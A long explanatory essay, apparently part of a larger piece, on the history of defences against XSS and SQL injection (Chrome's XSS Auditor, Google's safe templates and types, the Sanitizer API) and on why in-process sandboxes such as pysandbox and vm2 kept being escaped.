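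Microsoft's edits could also alter the structure of a page so that harmless text became a script, which created an XSS flaw where there had been none. After researchers demonstrated this, Microsoft added a blocking mode in 2010 that sites could request, and Chrome's engine soon offered one too. By 2016, most sites that configured the filter chose blocking. A participant in the discussion of West's proposal posted a scan of a million leading websites, in which 56,784 sent the setting that controls the filter and about 93% of those asked for blocking. A Google engineer wrote that the company requested blocking for almost all its applications, and that it had suffered XSS attacks specific to Internet Explorer in a few places where it forgot to do so.

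West proposed making blocking the default in Chrome as well. He called editing "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds" because an unsuspecting site couldn't protect itself. Some of Google's security staff wanted to remove the Auditor, but West disagreed. The other developers accepted his proposal, and blocking became the default in Chrome 57.

### False positives on purpose

Other sites can detect when the Auditor blocks a page, and attackers can use this to learn what the page contains. Suppose a customer is logged in to the shop, and a script in the shop's page contains the customer's four-digit membership number. The customer visits an attacker's site. The same-origin policy prevents that site from reading the shop's page, but the site can make the browser load the page with extra text in the address. This text is the attacker's guess at the shop's script, including the number.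 If the guess is right, the Auditor finds the same script in the request and the page and blocks the page; otherwise, the page loads normally.

The attacker now only needs to find out whether the page loaded. Browsers reveal a few facts about pages on other sites, such as how many frames (pages displayed inside another page) they contain. A blocked page has no frames, so the attacker can keep guessing until a page that should have frames shows none.

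The shop in this example has no XSS flaw, and its programmers have made no mistake. The attacker deliberately triggers a false positive and learns the number from the Auditor itself. This weakens the argument that the Auditor was only a safety net, because a site could be less secure with it than without it.

Researchers had known about such leaks for years. The earliest case Takeshi Terada could find for MBSD's *Information theft attacks abusing browser's XSS filter* (2016) was Thomas Stehle's attack on Internet Explorer, which measured the extra time the filter took to process a match. Microsoft fixed that flaw in 2011. It also made the filter match more loosely after ten suspicious attempts, so that a match no longer confirmed a guess. Terada found a leak in Chrome in 2014, but it worked only under fairly narrow conditions. For example, the secret had to be near the start of a script and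 have few possible values. Chrome's developers fixed that leak, but they could only partly fix a similar one that relied on counting frames, because hiding the number of frames would have meant changing a standard browser feature.

Terada doubted that any browser could eliminate the leaks. He concluded that no setting was right for every site. Letting the filter edit a page allowed attackers to tamper with sound pages, blocking the page leaked information, and turning the filter off left faulty sites with no protection. He thought a site with solid defences of its own should turn the filter off and one with doubtful defences should choose blocking, since a leak is usually less serious than an attacker's script running on the page.

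After new research into leaks, Chrome's developers made editing the default again in Chrome 74, which reached the public in April 2019. The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* reports that the old problem quickly returned. A researcher known as terjanq got an attack past a page's input check by using the Auditor to remove a script the check needed. He also said the change hadn't closed all the leaks. In May, two months before Sepez's announcement, Frederik Braun argued that Google should abandon the Auditor, and noted that Chrome's security team had dismissed an earlier proposal from Google's security team to retire it.

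### Removal

Microsoft had already abandoned its filter, partly because of a bug. Eric Lawrence, a program manager there, explains the decision in text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018). In April 2018 an update to Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, changed how the browser downloaded pages and accidentally made the filter check visitors moving around within a site and ignore those arriving from elsewhere, the reverse of what it was supposed to do. While dealing with the many bug reports that followed, the developers decided that the filter had long been more trouble than it was worth. It had needed frequent updates as researchers found new bypasses, and in the worst cases its pattern-matching took several seconds of processor time. Microsoft removed it from test versions on 25 July, as announced in *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17723 and Build 18204* (2018),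 and from the public release with the October 2018 update to Windows.

Chrome's developers disabled the Auditor permanently on 5 August 2019 and removed its code for Chrome 78. West had approved the removal, though he wrote, "I wish we could have made this work". Firefox had never shipped a filter of this kind.

That left Safari, whose engine, WebKit, still contained the Auditor. In *Intent to Remove*, Fulgham (2021) told WebKit's developers on 20 September 2021 that the Auditor had been "a great idea in its day" but now took far more maintenance than its "small (perhaps nonexistent)" benefit justified. They began removing it that month, and Apple lists it among the features removed in Safari 15.4.

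Fulgham wrote that other browsers had moved to newer defences such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site tell the browser which scripts it may run. The browser then enforces the site's rule without having to guess where a script came from. Lawrence also recommended that sites use Content Security Policy, along with server software designed to prevent script injection, for example by escaping text according to where it appears on the page.

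## Safe programming interfaces for web pages and queries at Google

By 2014 Google was using software of this kind for many of its own sites, and Christoph Kern, one of its security engineers, explained why the company needed it. Outside researchers reported XSS more often than any other flaw in Google's web applications. The usual advice, which Kern admitted he had also given, was to teach programmers the escaping rules and then review or test their code. Following it reduced the number of XSS bugs at Google, but nobody could be confident that a large application had none.

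Kern's explanation was that the task is too demanding for people. A large web application may put outside text into its pages in hundreds of places, and one escaping mistake can expose the whole application. Kern noted in 2024 that even experienced programmers who understand XSS thoroughly sometimes make this mistake, and that testing and review catch only a fraction of the resulting vulnerabilities.

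Kern blamed the interfaces, the functions that programmers call to add content to a page or query a database. Most of them accept an ordinary string, the general-purpose type for text. The string may contain HTML that the programmer wrote, a properly escaped surname or a stranger's script, and the function treats all three as code. On this view, an XSS bug is mainly a fault in the tools, and the people who build them should make such bugs impossible.

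### The journey of an album title

Kern's main example is an imaginary photo-sharing site. When a user shares an album, the recipient sees a notification with the album's title. Suppose the title is "Lisbon <unedited>". The server stores it in a database and later sends it to the recipient's browser. There, one of the page's own scripts joins the title to the notification's HTML and assigns the result to `innerHTML`, a browser feature that parses a string as HTML and puts it on the page.

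The browser treats `<unedited>` as a tag it doesn't recognize, so the recipient sees an album called "Lisbon". This is the same kind of accident as O'Malley's apostrophe. An attacker could exploit it by putting a script in the title.

Escaping the title would fix the bug, but a reviewer can't tell from the line with `innerHTML` whether somebody has already escaped it. To find out, the reviewer has to trace the title back through the browser script, the server and the database to the form where a user typed it. Knowing that a string came from the database doesn't help much, because the database also holds settings that the site's staff wrote. A real application may have thousands of these paths, which branch, merge and change with every new version. Google tried tools that trace the paths automatically, but they missed some bugs and reported others that didn't exist.

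### Templates that choose the escaping

The first part of Google's remedy is a template system. A template is HTML written in advance with marked gaps, such as `<p>Ana shared {title} with you</p>`. Many template systems already escaped whatever went into the gaps, but most of them used the same HTML escaping everywhere. That works for a title between two tags but fails in some other positions.

In a link, for example, the address itself may be dangerous. Some addresses make the browser run a script when the user follows them, even if they contain no angle brackets or quotation marks. The template system therefore has to check that the address is of a permitted kind, such as one beginning with "https". A value in a script inside an HTML tag must be escaped first for the script and then for the HTML, because the browser undoes the escaping in the opposite order. Kern describes a programmer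 who called both correct functions in the wrong order. The page worked for a category called "Flowers & Plants" but was open to attack.

Google's templates use contextual escaping. The system parses the HTML around each inserted value, determines whether the browser will read the value as text, a URL, a style or part of a script, and adds the checks and escaping for that position. For the album title, it produces `Lisbon &lt;unedited&gt;`, which the browser displays as `Lisbon <unedited>`. The escaping happens on output, as Bogk recommended, but the programmer no longer has to remember to do it.

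The templates escape every ordinary string, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trace a value such as a title back to its author. Escaping everything rarely causes trouble, because most values on a page are supposed to be plain text. Google also made the templates strict, so a programmer can't switch off escaping for a placeholder where it is inconvenient.

### Types that record how text was made

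Some text has to go onto a page unescaped. The finished notification, for example, contains tags that the template's author put there on purpose. If another template escaped it again, the recipient would see the tags as text.

Google handles these cases with types. In many programming languages, each value has a type, such as number or string. A compiler, which checks and translates a program before it runs, can reject a program that passes a value of one type to a function that requires another. Google's engineers created a type called SafeHtml for HTML that a browser can display without running an attacker's script. The notification template produces a SafeHtml value, which other templates insert unchanged. Those templates escape the album title because it is an ordinary string.

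A SafeHtml value is only a string in a wrapper, and a program generally can't tell by examining a string whether it deserves the wrapper. The type records how somebody made the string. As Wang, Bangert and Kern explain in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), there are four ways to make one:

- A programmer writes the text out in the program's source code, where an attacker can't change it.
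- A strict template produces it.
- A sanitizer removes anything that could run a script.
- A programmer converts a string directly, after a security expert has reviewed that piece of code.

Google has six of these types for web pages. One is SafeHtml, and the others cover scripts, URLs that users follow, URLs from which a page loads code, and two kinds of style rules.

Google applied the same idea to databases. Its programmers must supply queries to Spanner, a database the company developed, as a type called TrustedSqlString. They can build one from text in the source code or from trusted configuration files, but the tool for assembling queries has no function that adds an arbitrary string. A programmer who wants to look up O'Malley has to send the name as a parameter, because code that joins the name to the query doesn't compile.

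### Refusing the unsafe calls

The types would achieve little if programmers could still assign any string to `innerHTML`. Google therefore changed its JavaScript compiler to reject the dangerous browser features and direct programmers to safe replacements. To find these features, Wang and colleagues read the specifications for HTML and the DOM and listed everything that could make a browser run a string as code. Google made the check mandatory for all its JavaScript in early 2018.

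The compiler rejects every assignment of a string to `innerHTML`, even a harmless one, without tracing where the string came from. This makes the check fast enough to run on every compile. The compiler does use type information to avoid some false positives. For instance, a program can freely set the address of an image, because modern browsers don't run scripts from there, but not the address of a script.

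The list of forbidden features is itself a blocklist, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't cover every undocumented quirk of every browser. Still, it is much easier to maintain than MySpace's because it names features that Google's own programmers might use in their code. Attackers can't edit that code, though they can endlessly reword the input it handles, such as an album title. Most of the forbidden features also appear in published specifications.

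Rewriting all the old code at once would have stopped other work, so Google exempted existing violations and had programmers remove them gradually. Programmers could also ask for an exemption when the safe functions couldn't do what they needed. Between October 2018 and February 2019, the security team received fewer than eight such requests a week on average. Later, the share of JavaScript changes that needed the team's review stayed below 0.1%. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption.

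JavaScript's types are loose enough that a programmer can deliberately get around a compiler check. Google's work led to a proposed web standard called Trusted Types, which moves the check into the browser. If a site turns it on, the browser rejects ordinary strings wherever they could become code and accepts only values of the right type. This check doesn't require inferring whether a script came from an attacker, which Chrome's XSS Auditor had to do. Can I use's browser support table, *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation*, lists the feature in Chrome and Edge from version 83 and in Safari from version 26. It shows the feature off by default in Firefox up to version 151.

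### Results and remaining bugs

One of Google's largest applications, with more than 1,000 templates, moved to strict escaping in early 2013. Google had recorded 31 XSS bugs in it during 2012. In the year to mid-2014 it recorded four, all in the first six months. A second large application was still being converted, and its count fell from 21 to nine over the same period. Kern called these figures anecdotal, because the number of bugs also depends on factors such as the amount of new code and the programmers' training.

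Wang and colleagues later counted DOM-based XSS bugs in another product, with a few tens of programmers working on its browser code. They found ten in the year before adoption, two during the year of conversion and one in the year after. From 2018, DOM-based XSS also made up a steadily falling share of the serious bugs that outside researchers reported across the whole company. A growing proportion of the remaining cases were in old, exempt code, even though the amount of that code was shrinking. This shift toward old code is better evidence for the interfaces than the decline alone, because another security measure would probably have improved old and new code together.

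In 2024 Kern reported a much larger change. Ten years earlier, a large, complex application such as Gmail typically had tens of XSS bugs a year. By 2024 the total for all applications built on Google's safe frameworks was in the low single digits, apparently also per year. Nobody had ever reported an XSS bug in the web version of Google Photos. SQL injection was "essentially a nonissue" in the company's internal code.

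These are Google's own figures, published by people who worked on the system, and they include only bugs that somebody found. They cover only applications that use the frameworks. Even so, a drop from tens of bugs in each application to a handful across all of them is hard to attribute to chance or less diligent bug hunting, especially since Google pays outsiders to report XSS.

Many of the remaining bugs are in old components that Google hasn't migrated. Others could come from mistakes in the template system, the sanitizer or a conversion that an expert approved too readily. A programmer can also load a script from an untrustworthy company by writing a fixed address into the source code, which the type system will accept. Kern mentions a few relatively rare kinds of XSS that escaping can't prevent. The design confines most of the remaining risk to a small amount of shared code, which experts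 can review thoroughly, instead of spreading it across every line that puts text on a page.

Other organizations can use the method, and Google has published much of the software. But Wang and colleagues list several conditions that made it easy for Google to adopt. Google's code is in a single repository that a small security team can inspect. Somebody reviews every change, designated owners must approve changes to certain files, and everyone uses the same compiler. Few companies meet all these conditions, and independent programmers usually meet none.

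### Text that has to keep its formatting

Album titles are an easy case because they are plain text. Kern's photo-sharing site also lets users describe themselves using fonts, colours and links, and escaping would display the tags as text instead of applying them.

In the unsafe version, a programmer switches off escaping for the description, which users write in a small editor on the page. The editor runs in the user's browser, so an attacker can change what it sends, and the server never checks it. A programmer could miss this because the editor itself produces only harmless formatting. Kern suggests that such a bug could arise when the programmers of the page and those of the server each think the other group is responsible for checking the description.

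In the safe version, the description has to be a SafeHtml value from when the server prepares it until it reaches the page. The server creates that value by passing the stored text through an HTML sanitizer. If a programmer forgets this step, the description is still an ordinary string, so the template escapes it. The mistake makes the profile page ugly, which users will notice and report, but it doesn't allow an attack.

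An HTML sanitizer first parses the text into a tree of elements, as a browser would. It keeps only the elements and attributes on an allowlist, such as bold type and links, and checks that each link uses a permitted kind of address. Then it writes what is left as new HTML.

Unlike MySpace's filter, a sanitizer doesn't need a list of dangerous elements, so it also removes elements that browser developers invent later. It produces its own tidy markup, which browsers are less likely to interpret differently. Deleting text can join the pieces on either side into something forbidden, but a sanitizer avoids this by removing whole elements from a tree.

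Sanitizers remove some harmless content. Google's sanitizer strips all scripts from within HTML tags because it cannot determine which ones are safe. Allowlists are practical here because a profile needs only a few kinds of formatting. The words between the tags can be anything, since they are only text.

The method has still failed, usually because the browser has to parse the sanitizer's output again. HTML can mean different things in different parts of a page. For instance, a browser keeps the tag for a table cell inside a table row but ignores it in an ordinary paragraph. A sanitizer that doesn't know where its output will go may build a different tree from the one the browser builds, and an attacker can look for text that is harmless in the sanitizer's tree but runs a script in the browser's. Researchers have found several such bypasses of DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer library,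 and its developers then had to fix them. The same kind of mismatch defeated PostgreSQL's escaping functions.

Browser developers have responded by building in a sanitizer, the Sanitizer API. Braun notes in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that with a library, a programmer cleans a string and then assigns it to `innerHTML`. The new function, `setHTML()`, does both. The browser parses the text in the context of the element where it will appear, removes what isn't allowed and inserts the resulting tree without turning it back into text. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists avoiding a second parse among the API's aims.

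According to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, Firefox was the first browser to offer the standard version, in release 148 on 24 February 2026. web.dev also lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146 and none in Safari, whereas Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* lists only Firefox and describes availability as limited. Either way, a site whose visitors use Safari still needs a library.

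### The record outside Google

XSS and SQL injection remain very common elsewhere. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks XSS first, as in the previous year, and SQL injection second, up from third. This was still the latest edition when MITRE updated its *News & Events* page (2026) on 28 October 2026.

The ranking covers 39,080 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from June 2024 to June 2025. Under the formula in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), each type of weakness receives one score for how many of the records it caused and another for how severe those vulnerabilities were on average. MITRE puts both on a scale from zero to one, relative to the lowest and highest values in the data, and multiplies them:

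score = frequency × severity × 100

A very common weakness of moderate severity can therefore rank above a rare one that gives an attacker complete control of a computer.

The list measures which flaws people find and report, not which ones attackers use. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It included only seven of the XSS records and four of the SQL injection records. In MITRE's separate ranking of the weaknesses behind the 182 exploited vulnerabilities from the same period, XSS came tenth and SQL injection wasn't in the top ten. Another form of injection, in which an attacker's text reaches the operating system as a command, came first. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* gives several possible reasons for the difference: scanning tools find some flaws more easily than others,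 attackers prefer flaws that let them run code, and some attacks are harder to detect.

The list also can't show whether programmers are getting better or worse. XSS records rose by more than 3,000 in a year and SQL injection records by almost 1,000, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) attributes this partly to an increase in records of all kinds and to changes in how organizations label them. The list also doesn't adjust for how much software exists. It does show that programmers were still making both mistakes in large numbers more than twenty years after rain.forest.puppy recommended parameters.

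Most of those programmers could have used prepared statements or contextual escaping, but they had to know about these methods and choose to use them. Nearly every language still allows joining strings, and the result usually works. Google's programmers don't have to know about the danger, because the unsafe version won't compile.

Google's approach is hard to reproduce elsewhere, for example in WordPress. WPVulnerability's *WordPress vulnerabilities in 2026* (2026) counts 59,713 recorded vulnerabilities of all kinds in WordPress and its add-ons, 91% of them in plugins. Large companies maintain some plugins and single developers maintain others in their spare time, so no security team can make them all use the same compiler. New records have increased quickly, though WPVulnerability attributes much of the increase to more people looking for flaws.

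CISA puts more of the blame on software companies. In a review it published in August 2026, 41.5% of the vulnerabilities in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belonged to types that had been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. According to Zorz's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), CISA considers their survival a failure of organizational culture rather than a technical problem. It wants companies to eliminate whole types of flaw during development. Google's experience supports that recommendation, and large companies have little excuse for still letting their programmers build queries by joining strings.

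The criticism is less fair to someone who maintains a plugin alone and depends on what languages and browsers do by default. Even in browsers with the new features, `innerHTML` still accepts any string unless a site turns on Trusted Types, and a programmer has to know about `setHTML()` to use it. Browser developers can't simply remove the old behaviour, because a vast number of existing pages rely on it, as old PHP programs relied on magic quotes.

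## Sandboxes inside Python and JavaScript

Prepared statements and Google's types keep a stranger's text from being run as code, so they don't help a program that is supposed to run a stranger's code. Suppose the shop starts hosting other sellers, and each wants a different discount, such as 10% off large orders or a free mug with every third purchase. The shop's programmers could build a form with dozens of options, or they could let sellers write each rule as a few lines of Python or JavaScript.

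Both languages can easily run those lines with a function called `eval`, which takes a string and runs it as code. But that code can normally do anything the calling program can, so a seller's discount rule could also read the customer database or delete files. Programs that accept plugins have the same problem, as do chat bots that run short examples for people learning a programming language.

An in-process sandbox is meant to offer the convenience of `eval` without the danger. The seller's rule runs inside the shop's own program, so it can receive the shopping basket as an ordinary object and return a price immediately. The rule is only supposed to access what the shop gives it.

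Hiding dangerous functions, such as the one that opens files, is the obvious way to build a sandbox inside Python or JavaScript, but code can often reach a function without using its name because objects contain links to other objects. A value links to its type, which links to related types. A function links to the data of the module that defines it, and an error links to the functions that were running when it occurred. Debuggers and testing tools depend on these links. If any chain of links leads from an object available to the sandboxed code to the function that opens files, hiding the function's name doesn't prevent the code from reaching it.

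### Tav's challenge

Python once had a built-in "restricted mode" for untrusted code. People kept finding holes in it, but it lasted until Python introduced new-style classes, which changed how the language represented classes. Van Rossum (2009), in the mailing-list thread *Challenge*, quotes this account from another Python developer, Martin v. Löwis, who blamed the new classes for the mode's end.

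The thread was about a possible successor, safelite.py, by a programmer called Tav, who invited Python's developers to break it on 23 February 2009. Safelite let its users read files, and the challenge was to find a way to write to a file. Someone called Victor, apparently Victor Stinner, did so the same evening. In *Challenge*, Tav (2009) thanked him and posted a new version without the function he had used. Tav added that removing nearly all the built-in functions would have made life much easier, "but this is way more interesting!!"

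A few hours later a participant called Farshid found another way out of the sandbox. Safelite passed the real file object to one of Python's standard functions, and sandboxed code could replace that function with its own. Tav had also proposed a small patch to Python that would hide the most dangerous links between objects. When the others found more such links, Tav reported that the patch had grown from six lines to seven and that he was "still happy".

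### pysandbox

Stinner thought Tav had found something interesting even though safelite broke so quickly. He built on safelite's ideas in a project called pysandbox and released version 1.0 in June 2010.

*Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) explains the design of pysandbox. Untrusted code started in an empty namespace, with no names defined, and received any outside object as a read-only stand-in. Pysandbox used an allowlist for built-in functions and modules, and a blocklist for the attributes of objects, which include the links described above. The split makes sense because Python has a limited number of built-in functions, while even simple programs use many attributes.

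Stinner already had doubts about pysandbox. Anyone who escaped from it could do anything the whole program could do, and he wondered whether running the untrusted code in a separate process was safer. In early 2010, he had also spent an hour testing the Python sandbox in App Engine, Google's service for hosting web applications, and reported seven vulnerabilities. According to *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010), Google replied that this sandbox was only a tool for developers that imitated the real barrier, which was in the operating system.

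Stinner (2013) describes the next three years in *The pysandbox project is broken*. A bot on a French Python chat channel used pysandbox to run code that people typed, and most of those people were trying to break out of the sandbox.

The first escape came three months after the release. Python keeps its built-in functions in a dictionary, a table of names and values. Sandboxed code could edit that table to replace functions the sandbox relied on. Stinner wanted a read-only table, but the interpreter accepted only a real dictionary, so he blocked the usual ways of removing entries from dictionaries. Somebody soon found another dictionary method that could change the table, and Stinner blocked that too.

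Seven months later, Stinner removed the time limit on untrusted code because it didn't work on long calculations inside functions written in C. He also blocked one attribute because a bug in Python let people use it to crash the interpreter, but had to unblock it on Python 2.5 because of a different bug. He blocked another attribute as a precaution, although nobody could use it to escape the sandbox.

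In autumn 2013, contestants in a security competition found two holes in pysandbox in less than a day. One was in the function that compiles source code. When Python can't compile a line, the error message quotes it, and contestants used these messages to read files that the sandbox should have blocked. The other hole let code follow links from an error report to the functions then running, and from those functions to the trusted part of the program. In 2009, Tav was already working out how to remove the link from error reports to running functions.

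Stinner fixed both holes and then gave up on the design. He gave two reasons.

The first was that the sandbox depended on the whole interpreter. Blocking the function that opens files isn't enough if an unrelated function, such as the one that prints error messages, also opens files. Being confident in pysandbox would have required checking every part of Python for similar indirect routes. Two of the interpreter's directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere could let code escape. Stinner called the compiler hole proof that nobody could put a sandbox inside CPython, the standard version of Python. One hole can't prove that much, but it does show that anyone building such a sandbox has to look far beyond the obvious places.

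The second reason was that the sandbox had become almost useless. Each fix took away something that ordinary programs need. Sandboxed code couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, and programmers couldn't pass it arbitrary objects. They couldn't switch off individual protections either, because the sandbox was secure only with all of them on. Stinner judged that pysandbox was no longer practical for anything more complex than working out `1+(2*3)`.

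Closing more escape routes meant prohibiting more of the language, and even a sandbox too restrictive to use still had holes. Stinner concluded that the barrier should go around the whole Python process, for example with seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which operating system functions a process can call.

Others kept trying, and in April 2016 Ribbens posted a new experiment in *Challenge* (2016) under the old heading, "Please break this!" Chris Angelico, who said he was no security expert, replied with a correction.

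### AngularJS's expression sandbox

AngularJS, a JavaScript framework for building web pages, let programmers put short expressions such as `{{ price * quantity }}` in a page's template and evaluated them in the visitor's browser. Until version 1.6, it ran these expressions in a sandbox that restricted their access to the rest of JavaScript.

The developers of AngularJS didn't intend its sandbox as a security feature, although they patched it repeatedly as researchers found ways out. AngularJS's *Security* guide explains that anyone who controlled a template could always run arbitrary JavaScript. The developers removed the sandbox in version 1.6 because other programmers kept relying on it for security.

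Programmers usually went wrong by building a template on the server that joined their own text to a visitor's, as in the O'Malley query. The visitor could then add an expression, and AngularJS would run it. According to the guide, even a perfect sandbox wouldn't have made this safe, and the guide links to an attack on a sample application that involved no sandbox escape. Expressions can use a page's own data and functions, which may be enough for an attacker to do harm. The remedy is to stop visitors from changing templates.

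Removing the sandbox made badly built sites somewhat easier to attack, but AngularJS's developers were more worried that the sandbox made programmers careless. Shiflett had the same concern about magic quotes, but PHP's developers took much longer to act on it.

### How vm2 guards the boundary

vm2 is a more ambitious sandbox for Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers. Patrik Simek started it in about 2014. Node already had a module, called vm, that gives a piece of code its own set of global objects, but code could easily get out of it. Simek wanted a real barrier that was still fast enough to use within a single process.

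His main tool was the proxy, then a new feature of JavaScript. A proxy stands in for another object and runs the programmer's code whenever other code reads, changes or calls it. If the shop used vm2, a seller's rule would receive a proxy for the basket. When the rule read the list of items, the proxy would wrap the list in another proxy before returning it, so the rule should never hold any of the shop's own objects.

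cmdresearch's *JS Sandbox Fundamentals* describes some of the details. Numbers and strings pass through as they are, because a proxy can stand in only for an object or a function. vm2 replaces the built-in objects that can turn text into new functions with an empty object. It also keeps private copies of the standard functions it depends on, so sandboxed code can't substitute its own versions, as Farshid did with safelite.

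In principle, vm2 is a structural defence, because it doesn't depend on recognizing hostile code. But the proxies protect only objects that pass through them. The JavaScript engine also gives objects directly to running code, such as the error it creates when a function fails or the result of a finished background task. If one of these objects belongs to the shop's side and reaches the seller's rule unwrapped, the rule can follow the object's links into the rest of the program.

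vm2 needs a separate rule for each of these routes. It rewrites sandboxed code that catches errors, so that it can check each error first, and it cleans the results of background tasks. The protection is only as good as this collection of rules. Like MySpace's blocklist, the collection is complete only if its authors know every route, in this case every way for the engine to hand over an object.

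### The end of vm2 and its return

In spring 2023, four vm2 releases in a row, 3.9.15 to 3.9.18, each fixed a critical sandbox escape, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE History*. The first escape involved a function that cleans up after errors in background tasks. *Sandbox Escape in vm2@3.9.15* (Lee, 2023) reported the second on 8 April, in the release that fixed the first. The maintainers released a fix three days later, and had fixed a third escape by 20 April and a fourth by 19 May.

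Simek ended the vm2 project in mid-2023. He wrote that the maintainers faced "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and that recent reports had shown the problem went beyond a single flaw. He blamed the growing complexity of Node and recommended isolated-vm, which gives untrusted code separate memory inside the JavaScript engine. Until then, vm2's feature list had included the line "Is immune to all known methods of attacks". That may have been true after each update, but the same could be said of any up-to-date blocklist.

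Simek revived vm2 in late October 2025 with a change titled "Resurrection" and a new version, 3.10. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports finding no explanation for the decision. Version 3.10 patched one of the escapes left open in 2023, but researchers later bypassed the patch.

A critical escape from vm2 followed in January 2026. vm2 cleaned the results of background tasks when they arrived through one kind of promise (an object that stands for a result that isn't ready yet), but not the kind that JavaScript's asynchronous functions return. A short fix added the same cleaning to the second kind.

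A much larger batch came in May. vm2's *Changelog* describes version 3.11.0 as a coordinated release that closed 13 security advisories. On 8 May, CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) reported thirteen critical flaws, citing advisories from Simek. The two lists overlap, but CSO Online's includes a flaw that version 3.10.5 had already fixed. Seven of the 13 flaws fixed in 3.11.0 are rated critical. Others let sandboxed code crash the server or learn where its files are.

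By the time of that report, vm2 had reached version 3.11.2, because some of the fixes in 3.11.0 had created new problems. The maintainers had tried to stop one escape with a function that temporarily changed certain arrays and kept records of how to restore them. Sandboxed code could intercept these records, which contained objects it was not supposed to access. Another fix had wrapped some objects in the wrong kind of proxy, which also allowed an escape. Both mistakes have a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10, as high as some of the flaws the maintainers were fixing. A third fix had hidden vm2's internal controls from code that referred to them by name, but not from code that assembled the name while running.

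### A growing list of modules

vm2 also relied on a plain blocklist. Node comes with modules for tasks such as reading files and making network connections, and a programmer can choose which ones sandboxed code may load. The programmer can list them individually or use an asterisk to allow nearly all of them. Some modules are so powerful that loading them amounts to an escape, so version 3.11.0 blocked eight of them even if the programmer had allowed them.

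The list of banned modules was too short. Version 3.11.4, which closed ten advisories, added to it a module that could load any other module, four modules that could read data from the whole program, and a variant of an already banned module with a slightly different name. It also stopped the asterisk from including Node's undocumented internal modules. Later reports identified two more modules that could reveal or change the host's settings. The list had also omitted perhaps the most obvious danger, the module that starts other programs on the computer, which the maintainers addressed in version 3.12.1.

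vm2's documentation had warned that the asterisk included that module and told programmers not to use it for untrusted code. It gave a reason that applies to blocklists generally: the asterisk "can be dangerous as new built-ins can be added."

An allowlist is better only if the software compares names correctly. OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (27 September 2026) described another critical flaw. In one configuration, vm2 checked only whether a module's location began with the location of a permitted module. If the shop had allowed a module in a folder called `tax`, the sandbox would also have accepted one in `taxi`. A module accepted this way ran outside the sandbox, with the full powers of the program.

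### New features open new routes

Many of the 2026 flaws involved features that JavaScript or Node had gained after vm2's developers wrote the relevant rules:

- Recent versions of JavaScript have a type of error that can contain other errors. vm2 didn't clean the errors inside it, which allowed the escape on Node 24 recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026). After the maintainers fixed this, a researcher noticed that vm2 still ignored the field in which an error can record its cause, a feature from 2022.
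- WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code, was the route in an escape that worked only on Node 25, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026). Another escape used a newer feature that connects WebAssembly to promises, which Node 26 turns on by default. The maintainers removed that feature from the sandbox, and a researcher then found a similar route through a different WebAssembly function.
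- Node uses special hidden keys to control how some objects behave. vm2 at first blocked two of the nine dangerous ones. Version 3.11.4 stopped sandboxed code from requesting any key in the family, but other checks still used a fixed list. Node 25.8 had two keys that weren't on it.
- vm2 removed the host's file names from error reports in version 3.11.0. Node had meanwhile added a separate function that returned much of the same information.

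One escape worked on Node 26 because the engine's new way of speeding up promises skipped a check that vm2 depended on. The escape didn't need a new language feature, so a programmer reading about new features would have had no reason to notice the change.

The people who develop JavaScript and Node can't check each new feature against every sandbox built on top of them. Unless a sandbox's developers act, a new feature is usually available inside it immediately. This is the "default permit" that Ranum complained about. New-style classes caused the same problem for Python's restricted mode, so even a blocklist that was complete when it was written can fail as the language gains features.

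A JavaScript sandbox could work like an HTML sanitizer and allow only a fixed part of the language. But people choose vm2 because they want to run ordinary JavaScript, including packages that other programmers keep updating. A sandbox that excluded every new feature would gradually stop running those packages. vm2's fixes have already caused smaller compatibility problems. One fix broke standard operations on some arrays until version 3.11.5.

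vm2's maintainers have responded by writing general rules as well as individual fixes. One rule is that no object visible in the sandbox may inherit directly from an object outside it. A rule like this can cover features that don't exist yet, which is a real improvement on a list of names. Somebody still has to find all the code that breaks it, though. Soon after the maintainers adopted one such rule, a researcher found a violation in a different file, though it didn't yet allow an escape.

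GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists 45 advisories for 2026. Some concern crashes or leaks instead of escapes, and the total depends partly on how many people are looking for flaws. The total matters less than the repetition. Several entries report that earlier fixes were incomplete, and one researcher complains that four previous reports had used the same technique but "it was never patched".

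The UAE Cyber Security Council warned of four flaws in SandboxJS, another JavaScript sandbox, all rated 10, the maximum severity. SCI, which runs programs written in the language Clojure, limits them to an allowlist of functions. Borkent explains in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* that the allowlist doesn't work when SCI itself runs on JavaScript, because a few permitted functions can read any property of a JavaScript object. Programs can use these functions to follow the links between objects, as they could in the Python sandboxes.

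### When an in-process sandbox is still useful

Simek and the other maintainers now acknowledge on vm2's introductory page that JavaScript offers so many ways to get from one object to another that an airtight in-process sandbox is extremely difficult to build. They warn that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and tell users to install updates promptly and never to make vm2 their only protection.

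There is still a case for using an in-process sandbox. A discount rule inside the shop's process can work with the basket directly and get an answer immediately. A rule in a separate process needs a copy of the basket, which the shop has to serialize and send. Stinner found this awkward when he tried to move pysandbox's untrusted code into its own process, and he listed it among the project's problems. Containers and virtual machines isolate code more strongly, but they take time to start and use more memory. This overhead could matter for a small calculation that runs thousands of times a minute.

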